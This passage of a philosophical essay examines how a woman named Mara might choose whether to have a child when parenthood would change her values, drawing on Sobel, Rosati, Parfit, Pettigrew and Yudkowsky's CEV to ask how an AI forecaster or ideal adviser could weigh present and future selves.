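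Researchers can correct for this difference if they have recorded whatever caused it. They can also study groups in which chance partly determines who has a child, such as couples who are trying to conceive. Comparing those who have a child within three years with those who don't comes closer to random assignment. But all of these couples wanted a child, and Mara doesn't. We could learn more about people like her from births after contraceptive failure, but these are rare. In the survey that Sivak and colleagues used, 337 women had partners and did not expect another child, and only 12 of them had one within three years. Women who become pregnant by accident may also decide whether to continue the pregnancy, so even in this group chance does not fully determine who has a child.

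The last obstacle is that hearing a prediction can change the result. Villiger takes an example from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who points out that a film recommender can become more accurate by changing viewers' tastes. If it keeps suggesting the same sort of film, people may come to like that sort of film. A forecast about parenthood could work in a similar way, if Mara looked harder for the joys that she had been led to expect. Let *r*₀ be the rating she would have given without hearing a forecast, *f* the forecast, and *k* the strength of its influence, from 0 to 1. A simple model of her eventual rating is

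*r* = (1 − *k*)*r*₀ + *kf*,

which makes the forecast's error

*f* − *r* = (1 − *k*)(*f* − *r*₀).

If *r*₀ is 7, *f* is 9 and *k* is 0.5, she ends up at 8, and the forecast seems off by one point when it was really off by two. If *k* is 1, every forecast comes true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another. The forecast could also leave her below 7, if she expected a 9 and was disappointed. A more capable model could try to allow for its own influence, but it might also be more persuasive.

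### A study that would measure real skill

Researchers could learn much more by making forecasts before people change and keeping them sealed. They might recruit adults without children, whether or not they want any, and ask them to rate the lives open to them, rank their values and make difficult trade-offs. Repeating the questions a month later would show how noisy each person's answers were. An AI would then write two forecasts for each participant, one for becoming a parent and one for staying childless. At follow-ups, perhaps three and ten years later, the researchers would open the forecasts and score the one for the life the participant had led.

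The score should measure how much the AI improves on a simpler method. If *E* is the average squared error, then

skill = 1 − *E*(AI) / *E*(simpler method).

A skill of 0 means that the AI added nothing, and 1 means that it was perfect, which noise would make impossible. What a positive score means depends on the simpler method:

| Simpler method | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changes | The AI can tell that people will change |
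| Add the average change among new parents | It can tell how a particular person's change will differ from the average |
| Use a simple statistical model of earlier parents' records | It finds something in the record that ordinary methods miss |
| Ask the participant for a forecast | It knows something about her future that she doesn't |
| Ask a close friend | It does better than the people who know her |
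| Give her the forecast for a similar participant | It is using facts about her and not only about people like her |

The second comparison matters most for Villiger's argument, because an AI that could not beat the average would have learned about parenthood but nothing about Mara. The AI would also need to predict values and rankings, since it could forecast her mood correctly and still miss a change in what she cared about. Participants should explain any changes in their own words, to help distinguish a real change of mind from a careless answer.

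Such a study would have to be large. About 15% of Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 had a child in the three years that Sivak and colleagues examined. At that rate, a study would need nearly 7,000 people who stayed to the end to include 1,000 who had a child, and more if only first children counted. Sivak and colleagues' survey had outcomes for only about a fifth of its original sample. With similar losses, the new study would have to start with more than 30,000 people.

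Existing surveys could provide a cheaper first test. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that some panels have asked the same people about their values and opinions for years, and recorded what happened in their lives. Researchers could give a model only the answers someone gave before becoming a parent and have it predict their later answers. They would have to make sure the model had not learned the results in training. Sealed forecasts about the future avoid this problem.

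In the full study, the researchers could also show some randomly chosen participants both of their forecasts at the start. If these participants' later ratings of their lives were closer to the AI's predictions than everyone else's were, the difference would give an estimate of *k*. Comparing the two groups would also show whether seeing the forecasts changed how many people had children.

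## Could one fully informed adviser compare every life a person might lead?

Suppose an AI wrote both of Mara's sealed forecasts and got them exactly right. She would know that she would rate her life at 9 as a parent and at 7 without a child, but the ratings would come from two different future selves, neither of whom had lived the other's life. An ideal adviser is supposed to solve this problem because she is one person who knows both lives and can say which she wants the actual Mara to want. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable, and the philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument a few months later.

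### Why the adviser has to know lives from the inside

An adviser who had only read about parenthood would know little more than Mara does when she looks at her table. In his later defense of idealized desires, Sobel explains that an adviser needs to know more because someone who wants a thing based on a false picture of it does not, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. He therefore gives authority to the desires a person would form if she accurately understood each option, including what it would be like to live it. He borrows Sidgwick's phrase for this understanding, "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

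Sobel was answering a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. New batteries can make a watch more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Enoch argues that people who think desires make things good have no reason to improve those desires first, because the desires would have nothing to get right. Sobel replies that improved desires can get right what each option would really be like. This seems a good answer, but it makes the adviser's authority depend on her forecast. If nobody could accurately foresee all the lives open to Mara, it is unclear why the adviser's wants should count for more than Mara's own.

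Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (writing as crazy88) examined whether Sobel's argument also threatens CEV, and identified two claims behind it. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. This resembles Paul's claim about parenthood, and her critics would again point to other people's reports. Those reports could tell the adviser how highly parents value their lives, but she also needs to place her own value on parenthood so that she can compare it with the value she places on childlessness.

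The second claim is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss, which someone might have had with any of several people. Once she has kissed one of them, she can't find out what a first kiss with another would have been like.

### Living the lives in turn

There are two obvious ways for an adviser to gain all this experience. In the *serial model*, she remembers everything:

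1. She starts out as Mara and lives one possible life, such as the childless one, to its end.
2. She returns to the point where Mara has to choose, and lives another life with her memories of the first.
3. She repeats this until she has lived every life open to Mara.
4. She compares the lives and gives her advice.

The problem arises at step 2, where the adviser becomes a parent after decades of childless life. Mara would become one without knowing how the alternative would have turned out. The adviser learns what parenthood is like for a woman who has already grown old once, which is not a life Mara could lead. In the earlier notation, the second life should start from Mara's own beliefs and values, *B* and *V*, but it starts from *B_T* and *V_T*, which the first life produced. The adviser's verdict may therefore depend on the order in which she lives the lives.

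People who test ice cream can clear their palates between flavors, but the only way to clear away a whole life may be to forget it. Sobel considers this more promising, and calls it the *amnesia model*:

1. The adviser lives one life just as Mara would, with no idea that she is an adviser.
2. A procedure erases her memory of that life and puts her back as she was at the start.
3. She lives the next life in the same way, and continues until she has lived them all.
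4. All her memories return at once.
5. She compares the lives and gives her advice.

Each life now feels as it would have felt to Mara, but comparing them at the end is still a problem. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. The adviser looks back with an outlook shaped by all her memories together, which may be far from the outlook she had during any one of the lives. Similarly, someone who has lost her religious faith may remember praying every day but be unable to recover what it meant to her.

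Mara's ratings show why better memories would not be enough. When the adviser's memories return, she must have some set of values. If she has Mara's present values, she may remember adoring the child and still prefer childlessness, by 6 to 4. If she has the parent's values, she prefers the child by 9 to 2. If she has the values of the Mara who stayed childless, she prefers childlessness by 7 to 3. Her memories might also combine to give her a fourth set of values, but we would then need a reason to trust it over the other three.

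Sobel also worries that so many memories might drive the adviser insane. If Mara faced just one choice between two options each year for 40 years, the adviser would have about 1.1 trillion possible lives to remember. Stipulating that the adviser stays sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to Mara to speak for her might go mad. In that case, no suitable adviser would exist.

### Too many voices, and one that prefers death

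Even if one mind could take in every life, we would still have to decide which Mara to inform. People's outlooks change over time, so a fully informed Mara of 25 might give different advice from a fully informed Mara of 60. Sobel calls this the problem of "too many voices". Muehlhauser and Williamson consider three solutions. We could listen to the Mara of one particular age, but the choice of age seems arbitrary. We could combine the advice, but we would need to know how to weigh one Mara's strong preference against another's. Or we could say that all the informed Maras would agree, but we would have to show this, and it seems unlikely.

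Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case in which the preferences of even two possible later selves are hard to reconcile. Whether you marry or stay unmarried, you will prefer the other. Each later self therefore recommends the life the other has, and you will come to disagree with whichever recommendation you follow.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who had reached perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead. She might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. The ordinary life could be good, and seem unbearable to her only because she is used to something much better.

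Yudkowsky, responding to Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, traces this to a known inconsistency in human judgment. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, an ordinary life 60, and death 0. If she judges the ordinary life as a loss of 40 and doubles that loss, she gets −80, which is worse than death, whereas she gets 60 if she judges the life itself. Yudkowsky thinks any extrapolation would have to remove this inconsistency anyway, because it can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The adviser should also have an accurate model of the actual person, so that she knows how much that person enjoys ordinary life.

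This deals with the contrast between the two lives, but not with an adviser whose standards have changed. After a trillion lives, she might sincerely think that a life without higher mathematics is not worth living. Her numbers could be consistent and still have little to do with what is good for someone who has never wanted to study it.

### Advice from someone who is no longer you

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati objects that a person may have no reason to listen to an adviser so different from herself. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the objection with a person who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If she has none herself, she may be unmoved by what the adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate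 and hears that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order a chocolate pie.

Railton's formula, in which the adviser says what she would want the actual person to want, doesn't fully answer this. The adviser now considers the actual person's situation, but her advice still comes from her own concerns. Shemmer reports that Rosati thinks someone could reasonably protest that the informed person is "not really her". Becoming informed might also have given the adviser character traits that the actual person would find repugnant.

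The objection depends on internalism, which holds that what is good for a person must be able to matter to her. Someone who rejects internalism can say that kindness would be good for the tactless friend even if she could never come to care about it. Rosati herself allows that we could accept the authority of an adviser who isn't the same person as us in the ordinary sense, provided the adviser's point of view addresses the concerns that made us seek better information. Mara's adviser might meet this condition if Mara had sought advice because she distrusted her own picture of parenthood. But Mara probably wouldn't accept a recommendation that depended on the adviser having stopped caring about Mara's work.

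Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because your tastes will be the same whichever one you try. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is harder because each life develops some sensibilities and suppresses others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to take on each personality in turn, and might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. That is fair, but a defender of ideal advisers still has to say what the adviser's preferences are and where they come from.

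### Asking less of the adviser

Bramble, in his review of Sobel's 2016 essay collection *From Valuing to Value*, calls the 1994 argument the most serious objection in thirty years to the view that things are valuable because we value them. Sobel holds that view himself, and in a postscript to the book he suggests two ways to rescue it. One is to compare possible lives two at a time, without comparing every life to every other, so that no adviser has to keep them all in mind. The other is to judge each life separately by how well it satisfies the preferences of the person living it, so that a life might score 74%.

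Bramble doubts that either would work. He does not think comparing lives in pairs would produce a detailed ranking. He also argues that a person's preferences about her own life are poorly informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have led.

Mara faces this problem even with only two lives to compare, because each life changes the values by which she would judge the other. If we score the two lives separately and treat her ratings as percentages, parenthood gets 90% and childlessness gets 70%. But by the same method, a life spent counting gravel after taking the pill would get 100%.

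Another option is to require less information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes "ideal" preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from "informed" ones, which she can form using accurate information and careful judgment. Fumagalli defends the second standard but considers the first untenable, citing Sobel and Rosati among its critics. Norlin likewise suggests that Rosati might accept a theory based on everything a person can know.

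This seems right for many choices, such as whether to have an operation on a painful knee. It also gives Mara an answer, but that answer would change if she had a child. Today she can know every number in her table, and with that information she prefers to stay childless. As a parent, she could know more, and her informed preference would be for parenthood. Both preferences meet the lower standard, so the conflict between them remains.

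### Which objections matter to an AI?

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that Sobel's objections do less damage to CEV than to theories of the good, because an estimate can tolerate some errors that a definition can't. An AI could also model several versions of Mara separately, each following a different path, and let them vote and bargain, rather than send one person through every life. Muehlhauser and Williamson conclude that this would avoid the problems with amnesia and provide some way to combine the versions' views, though the adviser who prefers death might still be a problem.

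Modeling the lives separately avoids the difficulties of relying on a single human memory. A computer can start every run from the same copy of Mara, so she has nothing to forget between runs and no sudden recollection at the end. But each version of Mara then experiences only one of the lives. Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge this, and say it might be fatal to a definition of a person's good but not necessarily to an AI's estimate.

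More computing power will not remove every objection, although Yudkowsky says that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. The disagreement between Mara's voices is not random error, so more modeling would not resolve it. If an AI modeled each of her lives a thousand times and averaged the results for each life, it would show very precisely that each woman prefers the life she led, with or without children.

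| Objection | Does it defeat a definition of Mara's good? | Does it defeat an AI's estimate? | Does it assume a humanlike adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed versions of her disagree | Yes, unless the definition says whom to follow or leaves some lives unranked | Yes, where the disagreement affects the answer | No |
| One life spoils the next | It defeats the serial model | No, if the AI models each life from the same starting point | Yes |
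| Remembering a life is not living it | It defeats the amnesia model | No, but the AI still needs values for comparing the lives | Mostly |
| The adviser might go mad | Only if she must resemble Mara closely | No | Yes |
| The adviser might prefer death | Yes, unless it excludes her bias | Only if the AI copies the bias | Mostly |
| The actual Mara might reject the adviser's concerns | Yes, if her good must be able to matter to her | No, but it weakens the case for acting on the estimate | No |
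| The adviser has no standpoint of her own | Yes | Yes, if nothing else supplies the values | No |

A definition could still work despite the first objection if it left some lives unranked, much as we can define "tall" without deciding whether every person is tall. But this is harder to accept when the unranked cases include some of the biggest decisions people make. An AI could also decline to rank Mara's two lives and let her decide. That might be best, but the extrapolation would not have determined what she would want.

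Some objections assume that the adviser has a human mind, but even these could apply to an AI if it had to simulate a life in detail to learn what that life is like. Yudkowsky insists on using abstract models, because a detailed simulation might create a conscious person. He admits that he has no good idea how to make a system that properly values conscious experiences without having any of its own. An AI might still predict Mara's ratings without a full simulation, but it would then have to decide whose values to use in comparing her lives.

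### Heroin and present values

Yudkowsky's answer is to use a person's present values. He imagines himself addicted to heroin and thinking heroin an absolutely great idea. If an AI deferred to that opinion because he would then have experience of the drug, it would have a reason to give him heroin now. Yudkowsky wants the AI to know that the addiction would create an overpowering craving, but not to count the craving as a reason to addict him. The AI should use his present values to evaluate the whole future, including the fact that he would have new desires and satisfy them.

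He contrasts this with "direct empathy", in which the AI takes on a future self's urges at full strength. Let *V* be a person's values now, *Vₓ* the values she would have after choosing *x*, and *U*(*x*; *V*) the rating that values *V* give to *x*. An AI using direct empathy chooses the option with the highest *U*(*x*; *Vₓ*), while one using Yudkowsky's approach chooses the option with the highest *U*(*x*; *V*). If a person would rate heroin at 10 once addicted but would now rate a life of addiction at 0, the first AI recommends heroin and the second rejects it. Mara would rate having a child at 9 if she had one and childlessness at 7 if she didn't, so the first AI recommends the child. Her present values rate the child at 4 and childlessness at 6, so the second recommends childlessness.

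This proposal is close to Sidgwick's appeal to what a man would now desire, and it is attractive for the same reason, that it stops people from making a choice good merely by changing themselves until they like it. It also supplies the standpoint that Rosati's chameleon lacks, because the AI can consider every life from one set of values without becoming a parent, an addict or anyone else.

Present values need not ignore later ones. Most people care to some extent whether their future selves will be satisfied, and Yudkowsky wants to preserve this kind of care without direct empathy. He concedes that he has not explained how to do this. One simple method would be to give a later self's rating a fixed weight *w*, so that an option's total score is

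(1 − *w*) *U*(*x*; *V*) + *w* *U*(*x*; *Vₓ*).

Suppose Mara's present ratings leave out her concern for later satisfaction, so that we don't count it twice. Childlessness then scores 6 + *w* and parenthood scores 4 + 5*w*, which makes parenthood better when *w* is above 0.5. Heroin, with the ratings given above, scores 10*w*. At a weight of 0.7, parenthood scores 7.5, heroin 7.0 and childlessness 6.7, so Mara would be better off as an addict than as a contented childless woman. To avoid results like this, she would have to care more about satisfying some future desires than others, and use her present values to decide which.

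A person's present values may mislead her about which changes to welcome. Suppose that a few years of close friendship would make Norlin's tactless person notice other people's feelings and care about them. She would probably be right to welcome that change, but by her present values it might just look like a new source of worry and a strange desire to be kind. An AI that refused to adopt this desire would reject the change for the same reason that it rejected heroin, which is that the experience would create a strong desire that the present person doesn't have and sees no reason to acquire.

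This also conflicts with Yudkowsky's hope that CEV will expose today's moral mistakes. A slaveholder could have known every fact about the people he owned and still not cared about them. Given his values at the time, he might have seen coming to care as an illness that would take away his income and peace of mind.

A reply to another of Rosati's arguments offers a partial remedy. Rosati objects that full information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) argues that we should count such ideals among her motivations. If the tactless person already wishes she were kinder, her present values include a reason to welcome the change. CEV's phrase "more the people we wished we were" also appeals to such ideals, and Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred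 is one. But someone who has never wished to be kinder has no such ideal for the AI to find, even if she would be glad of the change once it had happened.

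## Do the wants of the changed person count for the person now?

An AI that judges every option by a person's present values will reject some changes that she would later be right to welcome. It could avoid this by also counting the wants she would have after the change. But this is hard to justify when the change is deep, because the person with the new wants may no longer seem to be the one who made the choice.

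### The Russian who expects to lose his ideals

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he says, "I want you to think that I cease to exist".

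He does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document. Usually, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. But if a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can ignore his begging, because addiction clouds his judgment. The husband, though, is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because only the young man she married could release her, and in a sense he is gone.

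Parfit makes sense of this by comparing people with nations. Once we know how much of the English people and their political system survived the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether England survived. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, the same is true of a person. Her life contains direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. *Connectedness* is the number and strength of these links between two times, so it comes in degrees. *Continuity* requires only an unbroken chain of them. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of a particular day when she was 20, but her memory is still continuous with that day if, on every day in between, she remembered the day before. The rival Simple View holds that any future person either is you or is not, however strong the links are.

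Parfit says only that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible. That view may also support her position more than the young man's. Parfit thinks a person can plausibly claim that he binds only his present self. If the middle-aged landowner is a separate self, the young man has given away land that would have belonged to someone else.

An assistant would be in the wife's position if Mara made it promise never to help her have a child, then asked for that help ten years later. As a parent, Mara would presumably remember her present life and keep much of her character, so her connection to today's Mara would be weaker but still substantial. Parfit's view does not specify how weak that connection must become before the person who asked for the promise no longer exists, even though the promise still stands.

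### Does a parent replace the person who chose?

Other philosophers describe transformation more starkly. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote that big decisions change the beliefs and desires at a person's core, and so make her a "different person". Paul writes that some experiences may replace someone's core preferences with very different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* notes that this picture is sometimes called the replacement model, because in it the person who makes the choice does not survive to live with it.

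One argument for the model is that nobody can survive losing enough of her core features. Another is based on the limits of empathy. Paul holds that Mara can imagine herself, as she is now, looking after a child, but can't take up the point of view of a mother with a mother's preferences. This second argument seems to prove too much, because Paul thinks people also can't take up the point of view of their distant future selves, even when nothing dramatic has happened to them. By that standard, Mara in old age will have replaced Mara now, whether or not she has a child.

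Rebecca Chan keeps what is right about the replacement model without claiming that new parents have ceased to exist. She distinguishes being the same person from having the same *practical identity*, which consists of traits such as core preferences, life goals and ways of dealing with the world. Mara could become a parent and remain the same person but lose her practical identity. Chan argues that self-interest depends on practical identity. She applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. On her view, if faith would give an unbeliever a new practical identity, that happiness would not benefit him as he is now.

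Even if Chan is right, the later self's wants could still matter to the choice. Mara would have a reason not to become a miserable parent, just as she has a reason not to make anyone else miserable. Because the parent would have a different practical identity, that reason would be concern for someone else rather than self-interest, but it could still be strong.

Parenthood may also change people less than the replacement model suggests. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) describes a study by Reuter and Messerli that asked people how much various considerations matter in deciding whether to have a child. People with and without children gave similar answers. This is weak evidence, because the study compared different people instead of following the same people into parenthood, and it concerned only one decision. Still, we might have expected a larger difference if parents had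 lost their old practical identities.

### Changes that seem to make someone a different person

Psychologists have studied which changes people think alter who someone is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people treat moral traits as especially central to who someone is, and that Molouki and colleagues (2020) found similar results, with personality also ranking near the top. People also attach importance to traits they think shape the rest of their lives. For example, a philosopher who believes that philosophy affects how she approaches everything will regard giving it up as a drastic change.

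Molouki and colleagues also found that a change seems more drastic when people dislike it or think it is for the worse. They attribute this to people expecting to improve, so that a decline does not fit the future they imagine for themselves. The young Russian's case has nearly everything that makes a change look like a loss of self. His ideals are moral, they shape his plans, and he dreads losing them.

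These experiments measure what people believe, so they can't establish whether anyone has really been replaced. But they do give a reason to be careful when Mara says she would be somebody else as a parent. Two women could face the same change in their values, and one might hope for it and see it as growing up, while the other dreads it and sees it as the end of who she is. If an AI used their own judgments to decide whether their later selves counted, it would listen to the first woman's later self and ignore the second's. Later selves would then have authority mainly where the present self already approved of them.

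### Earlier wishes in dementia

Doctors and families face a real version of the wife's problem when someone develops dementia. An *advance directive* records how a competent person wants others to treat her if she loses the ability to decide. Some people use one to refuse life-saving treatment if they develop dementia, and then seem quite content once they have the disease. The law does not regard them as competent to change the directive, so somebody else must decide whether to follow it.

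The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sided with the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993). His example is Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed painting and peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Dworkin supposes that years earlier she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He separates her *experiential interests*, such as enjoying her sandwiches, from her *critical interests*, which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one. Treating her would serve her experiential interests. But Dworkin thinks her earlier decision still has authority, because she made it when she was able to decide what mattered in her life, and she can no longer form a new view of that.

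Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, defended the later self in a 1995 reply to Dworkin. She argued that the woman who signed the directive may have had little idea of what dementia would be like for her, and that the illness took away her chance to learn from it and change her mind. Dresser also doubted that everyone cares as much as Dworkin assumes about their life's overall shape. She thought doctors should consider what would be good for the patient now.

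Neither argument applies easily to Mara. Dworkin lets the earlier self decide because the later one has lost the ability to judge her own life. A parent still has that ability and knows more about parenthood than Mara does. Dresser gives weight to the later self because she already exists and can enjoy or suffer what others decide for her. Mara's later self as a parent does not exist yet, and never will if Mara stays childless.

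### Listening to only one self

The simplest rule is to ignore later preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli attribute this view to Isaacs, who holds that a person should maximize expected utility using her present beliefs and preferences. Under this rule, Mara would stay childless. Strohmaier and Messerli object that people can be in open conflict with their future selves. Their example is Luke, who values work so highly that he resents the older Luke who will want to retire and go fishing. He might save less money just to stop his older self from getting his way, and Isaacs's rule permits this.

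Ullmann-Margalit proposed that people consult their higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew gives a case where this works well. Giang values seriousness in everything and can't see the appeal of frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would make him do so, so he has a reason to see more of her.

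Mara may not want to become someone who wants a child, but as a parent she could come to want to be that person and be glad she had changed. Her present and future selves would then also conflict over which wants to have. Ullmann-Margalit also recommends approaching big decisions in small, reversible steps, such as living together before marriage. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that nobody should try out having a child this way.

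### Sharing the decision among selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes a compromise in which all of a person's selves have a say. He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He later described treating himself, when making such a choice, as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves".

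The collective needs only one set of beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be accurate, so none can complain if the present self uses her own, provided that she has taken account of all her evidence. Values have no shared target of this kind, and a later self could reasonably object if the present self used only her own. Pettigrew therefore averages the selves' utilities. If *Uᵢ*(*x*) is the utility that self *i* gives to option *x*, and *αᵢ* is that self's weight, the total is

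*U*(*x*) = *α*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *αₙUₙ*(*x*),

where the weights add up to 1. When the outcomes are uncertain, the person picks the option with the highest expected total. Pettigrew defends averaging on the ground that a compromise should be no further than necessary from what each member of the group thinks. If a set of ratings is not a weighted average, some other set will be closer to every self at once.

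With two selves, this is the same weighted total that earlier balanced Mara's present and later ratings, except that *w* is now the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on the later self that each choice would produce. The totals are

life with a child: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

childless life: 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*.

As before, having the child scores higher only if Mara's later self counts for more than her present self, which here means that *w* is below 0.5. The calculation leaves out the parent's rating of 2 for childlessness, because that parent will never exist if Mara stays childless.

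These expressions are the same as those for Mara's forecasts when she projected her present tastes onto her later selves. Someone who deliberately gives her present self a weight of 0.8 will make the same choice as someone who cares only about her later self but misjudges that self's tastes in this way. An AI that saw only their choices could not tell which person had made a mistake.

It could also count the present self twice. Suppose Mara gives her present self a weight of 0.4. With accurate ratings, having a child scores 7.0 and staying childless scores 6.6. But if she supplies forecasts with a projection bias of 0.2, the later rating falls from 9 to 8 for having a child and from 7 to 6.8 for staying childless. Staying childless then scores higher, by 6.48 to 6.4.

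Mara's table also leaves out the chance that she would be unhappy as a parent. Strohmaier and Messerli cite research by Geißler and Laude in which about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood. If Mara had a one-in-five chance of rating life with a child at 3 instead of 9, the expected rating would be 7.8, and having a child would score higher only when *w* was below about 0.29.

### Who sets the weights?

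The answer for Mara depends heavily on *w*. Pettigrew thinks rationality places almost no limits on *w*, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. Following Parfit, he gives more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present self, especially those who share her values. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate why with a student who despises money but studies business instead of art because he expects to care about money one day. If he lets that future self decide, he may feel alienated from his own life.

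Pettigrew also gives some weight to past selves when the present self benefits from their sacrifices. Suppose Mara spent her twenties saving for a child she badly wanted, and now lives comfortably on the money. If her younger self rated life with a child at 9 and childlessness at 3, then with weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, having a child would score 6.5 and childlessness 5.7. If we leave out the past and keep the other two weights in the same proportion, childlessness scores higher, at about 6.4 to 5.9.

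Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it leaves the weights on different selves' values so open. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says that he should commit the money, and giving more weight to selves closer to his present one supports this. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same weighting would favor committing her money to portraits, though her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could add a rule that better values get more weight, but his theory would then need a judgment about which values are better, which averaging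 can't supply.

Weighting by closeness has another awkward result. Suppose a woman longs for a child and rates parenthood at 8, but becoming a parent would change her and make her miserable, and she would then rate it at 1. If both selves get equal weight, parenthood scores 4.5. If we reduce the later self's weight to 0.2 because she will have changed so much, the score rises to 6.6. A deep change might be a good reason to discount the enthusiasm it produces, but it seems a bad reason to discount suffering. A single weight for each self can't avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky's rule does, because it lets a distant self's wishes count more easily as a warning than as an instruction.

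### Putting two selves on one scale

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarizes two objections Paul has made to Pettigrew's proposal. One is that it treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, when she wants to see those futures as her own. Pettigrew could reply that if Mara can't take up a parent's point of view, as Paul believes, then she has to learn what she would want as a parent much as she learns what other people want. Still, treating a person as a group of selves leaves out how the parts of her life are connected. Someone may accept two hard years because of what they lead to, and the average will reflect this only if one of her selves already values those years together with what follows.

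Paul's other objection is that Pettigrew has to compare the strength of different selves' wants. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Isaacs raised a similar problem about averaging different parents' utilities, and here it arises within one person. Suppose one of the parent's points is worth only 0.7 of a point on Mara's present scale. The parent's ratings become 6.3 for life with a child and 1.4 for childlessness. She still strongly prefers the child, and nothing about her wants has changed. But life with a child now scores

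4*w* + 6.3(1 − *w*) = 6.3 − 2.3*w*,

while childlessness still scores 7 − *w*.

| Weight on present Mara | Child, original scale | Child, parent's ratings × 0.7 | Childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Childlessness is ahead by 0.7 + 1.3*w*, so it wins at every weight, even if present Mara has no say at all.

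The position of zero also matters. If the parent's scale runs two points higher than Mara's, her ratings become 7 and 0, and childlessness wins at any weight above 0. In an ordinary group decision, everyone rates every option, so adding two points to one person's ratings raises all the totals equally. Here the parent rates only the life with a child, so moving her zero changes only that total.

Pettigrew measures how strongly one self wants something by the risks she would take to get it. If her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 10, rating an option 6 means she finds it as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. *Value of risk in transformative experience* objects that risk may be part of what makes some transformative experiences what they are. Nobody could then compare having such an experience for certain with gambling on it, because removing the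 risk would make it a different experience.

Gambles also don't show how one self's scale relates to another's. Pettigrew rejects one way to relate them, which is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. He imagines a man who keeps thinking of worse outcomes. Each one becomes the new bottom of his scale and pushes his other ratings up, so lemon ice cream gets a higher rating although he likes it no more than before. Becoming a parent could have the same effect, because a parent can imagine losing her child. If this outcome is below her previous worst by half the length of her old scale, a life she would have rated 4 out of 10 rises to 6, although she thinks it no better than before.

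Another method comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) describes how someone using it ranks possible lives by imagining herself as the people who would live them. Mara would therefore have to empathize with her later self as a parent, which Paul says she can't do.

It is hard to find things that Mara will value equally before and after the change, even flavors of ice cream, because her ratings apply to complete outcomes. Even if her taste for chocolate never changes, "eating chocolate ice cream as a parent" will rise in value because it includes parenthood, and "eating chocolate ice cream without a child" will fall.

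Pettigrew's own solution is to compare the sizes of differences, so Mara does not need anything whose value stays the same. She needs to be able to judge that a change in how much she values something is as large as the gap between two things she values differently. Suppose that today she rates a life with work she loves at 8 and one with work she finds dull at 3. If the rise in how much she values life with a child matches this 5-point gap, the parent's rating of that life is 4 + 5 = 9. If the fall in how much she values childlessness matches a gap of 4 points, the parent's rating of that life is 6 − 4 = 2. These two matches fix the unit and the zero of the parent's scale.

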